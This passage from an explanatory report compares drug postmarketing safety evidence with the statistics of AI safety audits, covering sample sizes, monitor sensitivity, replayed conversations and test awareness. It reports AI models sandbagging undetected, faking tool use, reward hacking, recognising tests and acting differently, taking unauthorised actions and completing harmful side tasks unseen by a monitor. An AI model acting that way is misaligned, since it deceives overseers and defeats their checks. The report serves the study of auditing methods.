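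PML also ended sales of efalizumab, a psoriasis drug. Psoriasis can be miserable, but it rarely disables people as multiple sclerosis does, and patients had other treatments, so efalizumab stayed off the market while natalizumab returned. Downing and colleagues did not include natalizumab in their count of three withdrawals, even though patients could not buy it for 16 months.

### Do companies finish the studies they owe?

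A regulator that approves a drug with questions outstanding is relying on the company to answer them. FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms in Conducting Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* shows how many required studies were open on September 30, 2024, and how many had fallen behind their original schedule:

| Why the FDA required the study | Open studies | Behind schedule |
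|---|---|---|
| Serious safety risk (2007 law) | 885 | 218 (25%) |
| To confirm a benefit after accelerated approval | 113 | 19 (17%) |
| To test the drug in children | 620 | 252 (41%) |
| Approval relied on animal evidence of benefit | 18 | 0 |
| All | 1,636 | 489 (30%) |

Studies in children account for half of the late ones. More than half of the 70% on schedule had not started and were not yet due to start, so that figure is less impressive than it sounds. In CenterWatch's *Nearly One-Quarter of Postmarket Trial Reports Were Late or Not Filed in Fiscal 2020*, Jerry Avorn, a Harvard professor of medicine, made a related criticism of an earlier report. Whether a study counts as late depends on the timeline that the company first negotiated with the FDA, so a slow study can count as on time if that timeline was generous.

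Of the 316 studies that the FDA required in fiscal year 2018, companies had completed 112 (35%) to the agency's satisfaction by September 2024. Another 75 (24%) were delayed, and the FDA had released companies from 64 (20%), for example because the study was no longer feasible or would no longer be useful. The rest were awaiting review, in progress or not yet due to start.

Companies eventually complete most of the studies they owe after a drug is approved. The FDA's *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* covers 1,553 required or promised studies that were open at its drug centre when the 2007 law passed. By the end of 2024, companies had completed 72% of them, the FDA had released companies from 26%, and 28 were still open after more than 17 years. A company that misses a deadline for a required safety study breaks the law unless it can show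 good cause, and the FDA may take enforcement action.

Europe has had similar trouble. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* compared how far the duties attached to cancer drug approvals had been fulfilled in Europe and the United States after a median of about seven years. Half of the European approvals had all their duties fulfilled, but only one had them fulfilled on time, and all those with unfinished duties were late. In the United States, 5 of 17 approvals had all their duties fulfilled on time and another 8 had them fulfilled late. The comparison makes the FDA's record look somewhat better than it was, because it counts studies that the agency had cancelled as completed on time.

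When a company does carry out a required study, the results can lead to a drug's withdrawal. In 2020 the FDA gave accelerated approval to tazemetostat (Tazverik) for a rare soft-tissue cancer and a slow-growing lymphoma, knowing that 1.7% of patients had developed a new blood cancer. The maker, Ipsen, had to run a confirmatory trial, in which lymphoma patients took two other drugs plus either tazemetostat or a placebo. By March 6, 2026, according to the FDA, 18 of the 318 patients on tazemetostat (5.7%) had developed a new blood cancer and three of them had died, while the control group had no cases. Ipsen withdrew the drug from all markets that month (Pharmacy Times, 2026). Most of the 18 had been taking it for one to three years, so a six-month trial would probably have missed nearly all of these cancers.

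## Does the sample-size arithmetic hold for AI audits?

Suppose an auditor reads 10,000 representative conversations with a new AI model and finds no bad outcomes. By the rule of three, the rate of bad outcomes is probably below 3 in 10,000. If the model has 100 million conversations a day, that limit still allows up to 30,000 bad outcomes daily. These figures are illustrative, but the scale is realistic. People query language models billions of times a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026).

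The rule holds for a drug trial only if the patients are independent of one another and resemble the drug's future users, and the investigators notice every case. For an AI audit, the test conversations must likewise be independent and resemble the model's future use, and the judges must notice every case. An audit usually fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

### When the test misses most cases

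*Detection sensitivity* is the chance that a test notices a harmful behaviour when the behaviour occurs. Reading transcripts is slow, so auditors usually leave most of it to another AI model, which can miss things. If it catches only 30% of bad outcomes, the 10,000 clean conversations are worth 3,000 fully observed ones, and the limit becomes

3 / (10,000 × 0.3) = 1 in 1,000

At 100 million conversations a day, that allows 100,000 bad outcomes.

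An auditor can estimate sensitivity by planting transcripts of known misbehaviour among ordinary ones and counting how many the judge flags. The estimate applies to misbehaviour that resembles the planted examples, but sensitivity to other kinds may be close to zero. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without the monitors detecting it. In a passage that Transformer quotes, OpenAI wrote that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". A null result is therefore very weak evidence that the behaviour is absent, however many tests OpenAI runs.

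In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) searched about 700,000 samples of real ChatGPT traffic in the second and third weeks after the release of the company's model GPT-5.4, looking for new kinds of misaligned behaviour. They found none. The rule of three would give a limit of about 1 in 233,000, but they reported 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000, because their calculation included an assumption about sensitivity.

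Their limit is higher because they assumed that the search would reliably detect a new behaviour only if it occurred at least ten times in the sample. They also wanted 95% confidence of detecting up to ten new behaviours, which allows each a 0.5% chance of being missed. A behaviour has a 99.5% chance of occurring at least ten times if it would occur 20 times on average, so the limit is 20/n instead of 3/n.

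Nobody knows whether the search catches everything that occurs ten times. The researchers' main evidence is that a similar search would have caught *calculator hacking*, in which the earlier model GPT-5.1 used its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had looked something up. That behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers call the evidence limited. If a behaviour had to occur a hundred times for the search to catch it, the limit would be about 1 in 5,500.

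### A hundred scenarios, a hundred times each

A model chooses its words partly at random, so auditors often run the same scenario more than once. Suppose the 10,000 conversations are really 100 scenarios run 100 times each. Runs of one scenario tend to end alike, just as five courses of a drug in one patient do. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if every run of a scenario ends the same way. With m runs per scenario, the effective sample size is

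n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the effective sample is 10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5), or about 200. The limit is then about 1.5%, which allows 1.5 million bad outcomes a day. Running each scenario 1,000 times instead of 100 would leave the effective sample at about 200, but using the same number of extra runs to test 900 new scenarios would raise it to about 2,000.

The formula comes from work on averages and is only approximate when the count is zero. A standard model of uneven risk, the beta-binomial, gives a limit nearer 0.6%, which is still about twenty times the auditor's original 3 in 10,000.

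By this measure Anthropic designed its audit of Claude Mythos 5.1 well, with about 4,100 sessions spread over 2,100 scenarios. At the same correlation, they would be worth roughly 2,800 independent sessions, far more than the 10,000 runs in the example were worth. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an online summary of the method, reports that an earlier audit used 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 scenarios. If some behaviour never appeared in the 4,100 sessions, and the judge would have noticed it if it had, the upper limit on its rate would be about 1 in 900 sessions. But this limit would apply only to sessions like Anthropic's, and the company did not choose its scenarios to match ordinary use.

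Repeating the same request is still useful. Angell and colleagues gave five small models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a deceptive email. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. One harmless answer is therefore weak evidence that the next answer to the same request will be harmless.

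Small changes of wording can matter even more. The researchers had another AI model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to make it more persuasive. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes about once in 8 million tries. For the worst paraphrase, the rate was 28%. An auditor could run the original question 10,000 times, see no harmful answers, and calculate a limit that is correct for that wording but far too low for users who ask the question as the worst paraphrase does.

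### Auditors look for trouble

The rule of three also treats the test cases as a random sample of future use. In most audits they are far from random, because auditors search for the worst case. If auditors test for a behaviour they have thought of and don't find it, that can be stronger evidence than 3/n suggests. Suppose their hard cases provoke the behaviour 100 times as often as ordinary conversations do. If it never appears in 1,000 hard cases, its rate in such cases is probably below 3 in 1,000, so its rate in ordinary use should be below 3 in 100,000. Showing that with a random sample would take 100,000 conversations.

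The FDA uses similar reasoning with Hy's Law cases of liver injury, but it knows roughly how often they turn fatal. An AI auditor rarely knows how much more likely the hard test cases are to provoke a failure than ordinary use is. A clean result is also little evidence about behaviours that the cases were never designed to provoke.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search for the worst case may find a failure too rare ever to occur in practice. It may also miss a failure that does occur, because the auditors tried the wrong kind of input or the search ended too early.

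Ordinary use is also hard to define. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to off-label prescribing, where doctors give a drug for something other than its approved use and side effects appear that nobody could have anticipated. Generative AI is a more extreme case because its developers deliberately leave its purpose open. The paper also cites a count in which fewer than 6% of evaluations up to December 2023 took account of how people interact with the system. Anthropic ran into this difficulty when it tested whether a version of its new model without safety training could run influence campaigns. It classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

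### Replaying real conversations

Developers can get much closer to a random sample by testing a new model on what people have asked the old one. Williams and colleagues take recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another AI model checks that reply for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, from hate speech to lying about the use of tools. Because the conversations are real, they also give the new model few clues that it is being tested.

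The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out enterprise customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The estimates may not hold for any of these users or conversations.

They compared the replays with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of hard prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The table shows how four results changed from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, with the rates in the last two columns per 100,000 replies:

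| Type of output | Failures on hard prompts | Rate in replays | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0% → 0% | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 4.6 |
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 14.3 → 25.1 | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 7.7% → 0% | 19.7 → 12.0 | 13.2 → 11.4 |
| Sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | 100.3 → 92.1 | 88.7 → 110.2 |

GPT-5.4 had a clean result on the hard prompts for extremism, yet in real use it produced extremist content more than five times as often as its predecessor. It also had a clean result for non-violent crime, where the real rate had barely fallen. Across three releases, there were 13 cases in which a real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction in 12 of them and the hard prompts in seven. (A tie on the hard prompts counted as a wrong prediction.)

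OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which is impressive for behaviours this rare. But for GPT-5.4, the replays did no better overall than assuming that the model would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. This gives some support for interpreting a null result with Bayes' rule, starting from the previous model's rates, at least when the two models are similar.

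The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. An auditor who replayed 60,000 conversations would have had more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no cases. The rule of three would then have given an upper limit of 5 per 100,000, about a seventh of the real rate. The conversations were representative, but the replays did not reproduce the live service closely enough. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference in the software that ran the model, and they have since addressed it.

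Replays are also unlikely to catch the rarest harms. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. The company therefore treats replays as an addition to *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

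Agents are harder to replay than chats because they edit files and send requests. An unreleased agent with access to live systems could do the damage that its testers are trying to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another AI model simulate the responses of the agent's tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When the simulating model had a copy of the original code and records of earlier tool responses, a third model could hardly tell the simulated sessions from real ones.

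Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the previous model. If a behaviour never appeared in those tasks, the simulation could at best show that its rate is below 1 in 18,000, and only for work like that of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI warns in the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

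### What outsiders can replay

Outside auditors can't see private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. They replayed about 100,000 of these with recent OpenAI models. They note that in a sample of this size, a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. This matches the rule of three, since 3 divided by 100,000 is 0.003%.

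On average, the estimates were within about a factor of three of the real rates, but the errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents' work as for the rest. WildChat contains little such work. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank models from four developers by how often a judge found something misaligned in their replies. Of 55 pairs of models, 53 came out in the same order as in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for targeted audits. Sheahan and Carroll are uncertain why the rankings agree. A model's conduct in everyday chats may reflect how it would behave in extreme situations. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect everyday faults, such as making things up, which would make a good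 score weaker evidence against rare and serious misbehaviour than it appears.

### Estimating harms that nobody has seen

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with harmful outputs whose probability lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. An auditor would need three billion runs without a harmful output to rule out a rate of 1 in a billion by counting, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate such rates from far fewer runs.

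Angell and colleagues make harmful answers more common and then correct for having done so. They add a pattern to the model's internal activity that pushes it towards harmful answers. They then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, compared with the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer once in ten tries, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers. In 500 tries, the researchers should see about 50 harmful answers, and the estimate for the original model is

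(50 × 1/1,000) / 500 = 1 in 10,000

With plain counting, 500 tries would most likely have produced no harmful answer. In experiments, the method matched counts from 10,000 runs with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But it requires access to the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, and has been tested only on small models answering a single message.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, extrapolate from small tests to large deployments. They start from a query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. This is tiny for most queries, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest probabilities. As people send more queries, the highest probability among them tends to rise. The researchers found that when this probability is written as a power of ten, the size of the exponent often shrinks by about the same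 factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing a bad answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 10⁻⁴ probability. The tenfold increase in queries has shrunk the exponent by a third. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be about −2.7 for the worst query in 10,000, a probability of about 1 in 460, and about −1.8 for the worst in 100,000, a probability of about 1 in 60. An auditor who sent 1,000 queries and read one answer to each would almost certainly have seen no bad answers.

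To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated queries asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the pattern to the ten highest scores among 100 to 1,000 queries and predicted the highest score among 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings, 34% of forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

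A factor of ten is a wide margin for a decision about releasing a model, and a forecast based on ten scores can change a lot with a different set of test queries. The researchers extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would take six. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, because judging whole answers would have required many more resources. They also drew the test queries and the "real" ones from the same source. An attacker who changes tactics after release would break that assumption, just as patients who take an untested combination of medicines break the assumptions of a drug trial.

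### What a drug trial cannot do

An AI auditor can rerun a case 10,000 times from exactly the same starting point, whereas a drug investigator can give each patient a first dose only once. When a harm appears, the auditor can also return to the moment before it and change a single detail to find the cause. In Anthropic's automated audits, the investigator model can write the beginning of the tested model's reply. Reruns aren't free, though. Weidinger and colleagues report that running one large set of benchmarks on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones.

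Trials also need randomisation and large groups because patients differ from one another, but copies of a model are identical. An auditor can give the old and new models the same conversations, which provides a background rate without the worry that the two groups differ. As long as the old model still runs, the auditor can also add a missing comparison later, whereas Merck could not add a placebo group to VIGOR after the trial.

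Williams and colleagues used this advantage to find out why their forecasts had failed. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the replay. They concluded that a perfect replay would have cut the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5.

Auditors with access to a model's weights can record its internal activity and alter it. Drug investigators can check a blood sample for early damage, but they can't switch off one process in a patient's body and repeat the same week. When testing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for signs that the model recognised a test without saying so, and suppressed the internal representations of that awareness.

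Outside auditors usually lack this access, and often can't read the model's reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from their judge, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for cases in which a model concealed its uncertainty.

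## Where does the comparison between drugs and AI models fail?

An auditor can rerun a model thousands of times, which no investigator can do with a patient. But an audit that finds no problems has weaknesses that a clean drug trial lacks or seems to lack. Several of these weaknesses have appeared in medicine before, mainly with vaccines, addictive painkillers and drugs that doctors prescribe for unapproved uses.

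### Models that recognise a test

A drug affects the liver in the same way whether the patient is in a trial or at home. A language model, however, may detect from the content of a test that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than it otherwise would, the auditor learns little about how it behaves outside tests.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of models' ability to tell tests from real use in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the highest scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents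 at work.

Li and colleagues tried 12 newer models on 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. The answers depended heavily on the question. GPT-5.4 classified transcripts from two benchmarks as tests more than 89% of the time when asked about their origin, but at most 5% of the time when asked about the motivation behind them.

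Li and colleagues treat models' scores at spotting tests when asked as a rough ceiling on how often they spot them unprompted, because a model that can't do the first is unlikely to do the second. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The rate at which models mention a test unprompted in their written reasoning gives a floor, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, saw such mentions in up to a third of some runs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic saw the rate rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

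To look for unspoken awareness of being tested, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In one audit of Mythos 5.1, a simulated user became dependent on the model over many months of conversation. The model handled this well, and nothing in the conversation mentioned a test, but the tool described its internal state with phrases such as "a reward-model scoring example". In other sessions, the model internally treated its surroundings as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. Most of these transcripts came from an early version, and Anthropic chose them because its monitors had flagged them, so they don't show how common either pattern is.

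In the card for the next version, Mythos 5.2, 43% of the audit transcripts contained internal signs that the model thought it was being tested and let this shape a real choice. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The blogger cheema, who reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), complains that the card's wording is confusing and that it barely describes how the model's behaviour changed. The second complaint matters more, since a model might behave well to pass the test, or badly because it thinks that nobody can get hurt.

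### How much does recognition change behaviour?

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes mixed evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. Knecht and colleagues studied models with published weights and found that voicing this suspicion had little effect on their answers. But Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one such model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark, and Schoen and colleagues found that it made covert misbehaviour less common. When Anthropic suppressed awareness of being tested in Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes became more likely to misbehave, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that Abdelnabi and Salem compared several models and found effects that differed in both size and direction.

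In a quick experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave the model a task that was easy to cheat on, with or without an opening line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. The blogger calls the work very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. If every test had the effect seen in Fable 5.2, though, an auditor's upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour would be about five times too low. After a thousand clean tests, the limit should be roughly 1 in 70, instead of the 1 in 333 given by the rule of three. If a model recognised every test of some behaviour and always held back, no number of clean tests would give any limit.

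Making the details of a test more realistic can't fully solve this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many of the risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't perform yet. A model given such a task could therefore reasonably suspect that it is being tested.

A model could also pass an audit by misbehaving so rarely that a few thousand tests would probably miss it. Anthropic checked whether Mythos 5.1 could do this by telling it to take a harmless action 1% of the time. When the prompt supplied a random string or a procedure for making one, the model took the action at a rate above zero but below 1%. When it had to find its own source of randomness, it never took the action in 4,000 tries, and neither did any other model Anthropic tested this way. Current models therefore seem bad at deliberately acting at such low rates, at least when someone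 else tells them to.

Models also mistake real use for tests. Li and colleagues showed six models real coding sessions, and on average the models classified about half of them as tests. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would therefore behave well in much of its real work too, which is somewhat reassuring. But this wouldn't help with a model that misbehaved only when it was sure it wasn't being tested.

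Drug trials have a mild version of the problem. Patients know they are in a trial and may take their tablets more reliably than they would outside one. Investigators also hide who is getting the drug, because expectations affect what patients and doctors report. This *blinding* works because expectations don't change how the drug itself acts.

### What was tested and what is used

A drug's active molecule stays the same while it is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that drug regulation depends on this, because regulators can combine the experience of thousands of patients only if those patients all took much the same thing. AI developers and their customers can retrain a model on new examples or connect it to new software, and either change can affect its risks.

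*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a model can become more capable without further training. With more computing time, it can reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. With tools and a memory, a modest model can become a powerful agent. Ansari suggests that extra computing during use might make up for a hundredfold reduction in training. An auditor who tested the model with little computing time and no tools would have tested a much weaker system than the one people could later build from it.

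An audit is sometimes too pessimistic because it tests a model without the safeguards that customers get. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without those safeguards, and it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Safety instructions on the company's own website also improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. In other cases the developer has to assume that one model's results apply to another. Anthropic audited Mythos 5 for misalignment and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because both are the same underlying model. The inference is sensible, but the safeguards around a model can change quickly. Anthropic revised the card for those two models two days after release, partly because it had updated one set of safeguards.

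Developers also release new versions too quickly for long-term follow-up. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June 9 and November 9, 2026. When a new drug later needed a safety action, the first action typically came after about four years. Few versions of an AI model stay in wide use that long.

Some medicines also change. Manufacturers update the strains in the flu vaccine nearly every year, and regulators accept the new version without repeating the large trials because the rest of the product and the manufacturing process stay the same. But small changes can be dangerous. In 1998 the maker of Eprex, an anaemia drug made by living cells, replaced a stabilising ingredient in the version it sold outside the United States. Over the next few years, some patients developed antibodies that stopped their bodies from making red blood cells.

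Prescribing a drug for an unapproved use is an even closer parallel to applying a clean audit of one model version to the next. By one common estimate, about a fifth of US prescriptions are for a use that the FDA hasn't approved. Doctors can reason from what they know about the drug and the body. AI developers have less to go on, although OpenAI found that the old version's rates of misbehaviour can be a decent guide to the new version's.

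### Users who want the harm

Most patients want a drug to be safe, but some users of AI models want help with a crime and will keep rewording a request until they get it. This makes the rule of three less reliable, because the rule covers only failures that happen by chance.

None of the 1,100 attempts to hijack Fable 5.1 through a web page succeeded, so the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 1 in 370. If the true rate is exactly that, an attacker who makes another 1,100 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The same is true for any number of tests, because the limit is set at the rate that would give a 95% chance of at least one success in that many attempts. A test in which every attack fails therefore can't rule out that an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did would probably succeed. Once an attack works, the attacker can also reuse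 it and post it online.

People misuse medicines too. The painkiller OxyContin releases its opioid slowly, but users found they could get the whole dose at once by crushing the tablets. The manufacturer introduced a tablet that was harder to crush in 2010, fourteen years after the drug's launch. The FDA now asks companies to assess the abuse potential of new drugs that act on the brain, which is much like red-teaming. But people who crush tablets mostly endanger themselves, while someone who gets past a model's safeguards may be planning to hurt others.

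Unlike a drug company, the developer of a hosted model (one that runs on the developer's own computers) can watch for repeated attempts at misuse and close the account before one succeeds. But monitors miss some harmful activity. When Anthropic told Mythos 5.1 to carry out a harmful side task on a real Linux computer without alerting a monitor, the model succeeded in 13% of attempts with extended reasoning and 22% without it.

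Hostile users are less of a problem when a test finds that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If experts can't get a version without safety training to help with a novel weapon, then users who get past the released model's safeguards won't get that help either. This holds only if the auditors push the model hard enough and nobody later adds the missing ability with better tools or more training.

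### One failure in many copies

Suppose a drug has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing liver failure in each user. If a million people take it, about 100 will be harmed, almost certainly between 70 and 130. Now suppose an AI model also has a million users, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that some event makes every copy fail at once. The expected number of failures is still 100, but the actual number will be either zero or a million.

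An auditor can't detect the second kind of risk by running more conversations. The trigger might be a faulty update or a new attack that works on every copy. If the trigger hasn't occurred by the time of the audit, 10,000 clean conversations count as only one observation, because they all took place under the same conditions.

Copies can also affect each other, because models increasingly work in teams. Anthropic lists this among the blind spots of its audit, in which the investigator model plays the other agents, perhaps unrealistically. The company also checks whether its models judge Claude models too leniently. Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts of bad behaviour 0.1 points out of 10 more favourably when told that Claude had written them. The difference is small, but it deserves attention when one Claude model judges another.

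Carpenter and Ezell call risks that spread in this way transmissible, and count them among the reasons drug-style approval fits AI poorly. The closest parallel in medicine is vaccines. In 1955, Cutter Laboratories sold batches of polio vaccine that contained live virus. The virus paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. Many of the victims were relatives or neighbours who had never had the vaccine. The 1954 trials could not have revealed the danger, because it came from a later manufacturing fault. Regulators responded by requiring stricter tests of each batch before sale. The equivalent for AI would be to test every update as well as every major release.

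Vaccine regulators have some help from specialists in infectious disease, who, Carpenter and Ezell note, know at least some of the warning signs to look for when a biological product might spread. AI auditors have much less experience to draw on.

### Compared with what?

An auditor who finds no cases of a harm doesn't need a control group to interpret that result. But some harms, like the heart attacks in drug trials, also occur without the product. If users of a chatbot become depressed or a company's software has security flaws, the auditor needs to know how often this would have happened without the model, and usually no one knows.

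Developers often compare a new model with older ones, much as a trial might compare a new drug with an existing drug instead of a placebo. Anthropic searched its training sessions in one large group of coding tasks for cheating that earned the model a reward. The rate was about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1 and between 0.12% and 0.44% for its predecessors. The lower rate shows progress, but a model that is no worse than its predecessor may share its faults, just as rofecoxib looked safe next to older painkillers with a similar risk.

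Drug regulators can also have too few untreated people to compare with. When nearly every child gets a vaccine, the few unvaccinated children tend to differ from the rest, so researchers often compare each child's risk in the weeks after a dose with the same child's risk at other times. An AI researcher could similarly compare a company's work before and after it adopted a model, though much else may have changed too.

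AI developers can create control groups more easily than most doctors can. They can give half their volunteers a model and the other half only a search engine, then compare how far each group gets with a task. After release, they can offer an update to a random half of their users and hold it back from the rest. Neither method would reveal harm to people who don't use the model.

### Taking a model back

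The developer of a hosted model can cut off every user at once, whereas many patients still had rofecoxib tablets at home when Merck withdrew the drug. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on June 9, 2026, and access to them ended three days later after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic later restored access to Fable 5, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* page, while the drug natalizumab took 16 months to return to the market after its withdrawal.

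Withdrawing a model quickly helps only after someone has noticed the harm. A model that has 100 million conversations a day and fails in 1 of every 10,000 would fail 10,000 times on its first day. Withdrawal can also harm customers who depend on the model for their work, just as some patients with multiple sclerosis depended on natalizumab.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy and no one can recall it. Ansari notes that further training can strip out the safeguards built into such a model. Controls on the computers that run it may survive, but only where the model runs on a platform that enforces them. The nearest thing in medicine may be a gene therapy, which doctors can stop giving but can't remove from patients who have already had it. Those patients can't copy the therapy and pass it on, though, as people can with a model.

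Carpenter and Ezell add that a model can be dangerous before it is released. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, and few people would want to steal it. A developer that decides a model is too dangerous to release still has the weights, which someone could steal and use.

### Could a regulator approve a model like a drug?

Under *approval regulation*, as Carpenter and Ezell define it, a regulator requires tests of a product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead with it. Drug companies test more thoroughly than they otherwise would, and follow the regulator's methods more closely, because they can't sell a drug without its consent. They also have a reason to stay on good terms with the regulator, because they will need its approval for their next drug.

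Carpenter and Ezell's biggest doubt is about what an AI regulator should test for. Toxicologists can measure liver damage, and they know how it progresses and roughly how often it kills. For the most capable AI models, some harms have no known probability, and there may be others that no one has thought of. Red-teaming is biased towards scenarios that people have already imagined. Financial regulators had the same problem before 2008, and their stress tests did not include a steep enough fall in house prices.

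Before thalidomide, few people expected a sedative to cause limb defects. Regulators could then check every later drug for birth defects, because each one acts on the same human body. A more capable AI model may cause harms that no earlier model could have caused, which would make a list based on past incidents less useful.

A regulator also has to know whom to regulate, which is harder for AI models than for drugs. One company usually takes responsibility for a drug's trials and has to register them. AI developers supply their models to other companies, which build products with them. Those companies may weaken the safeguards, yet they often lack the expertise and access to test the result. A laboratory might also train a model in secret, although a very large training run needs so much computing power that the owner of the data centre would probably notice. Doctors, pharmacists and insurers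 do much to control how people use approved drugs. AI has few equivalents so far, though medicine's own controls are fairly loose, since doctors can prescribe drugs for unapproved uses.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open whether approval can work for AI. The US drug law of 1906 let the government act only against products already on sale, and approval before sale developed over the following decades along with pharmacology and statistics. AI regulators might similarly start with registration and reporting and learn from the results. But Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the first severe harm under this approach might be hard to recover from.

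### Evidence and remedy

Evaluation awareness, changes to the product and hostile users all weaken a null result, because each can make future use unlike the tests. Auditors can't fix this by running more tests of the same kind. The risk that many copies will fail together also weakens a null result, but mainly for triggers that had not occurred by the time of the audit.

Because copies of a model are identical, a null result is also stronger evidence for a model than for a drug. A drug that harmed none of 1,500 patients may still harm the next one, who has a rare gene or a weak kidney. The next copy of a model has the same weights as the one audited, so if the inputs, tools and safeguards are also the same, its behaviour can differ from what the auditors saw only by chance. The lack of a control group does not affect a count of zero, but it weakens any claim that a model does not make a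 common harm more frequent.

Being able to withdraw a model limits the harm if the developer wrongly judges it safe, but has no bearing on whether it is safe. A developer that can switch its model off within minutes, and would notice any harm quickly, risks less by relying on a weak null result than one about to publish the weights.

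## What problems have appeared after AI models passed their tests?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described serious problems that their tests did not predict. Some affected ordinary users after release, as rofecoxib's did. Others happened during the companies' own testing or internal use, so they are more like harms during a drug trial.

### An update that users liked

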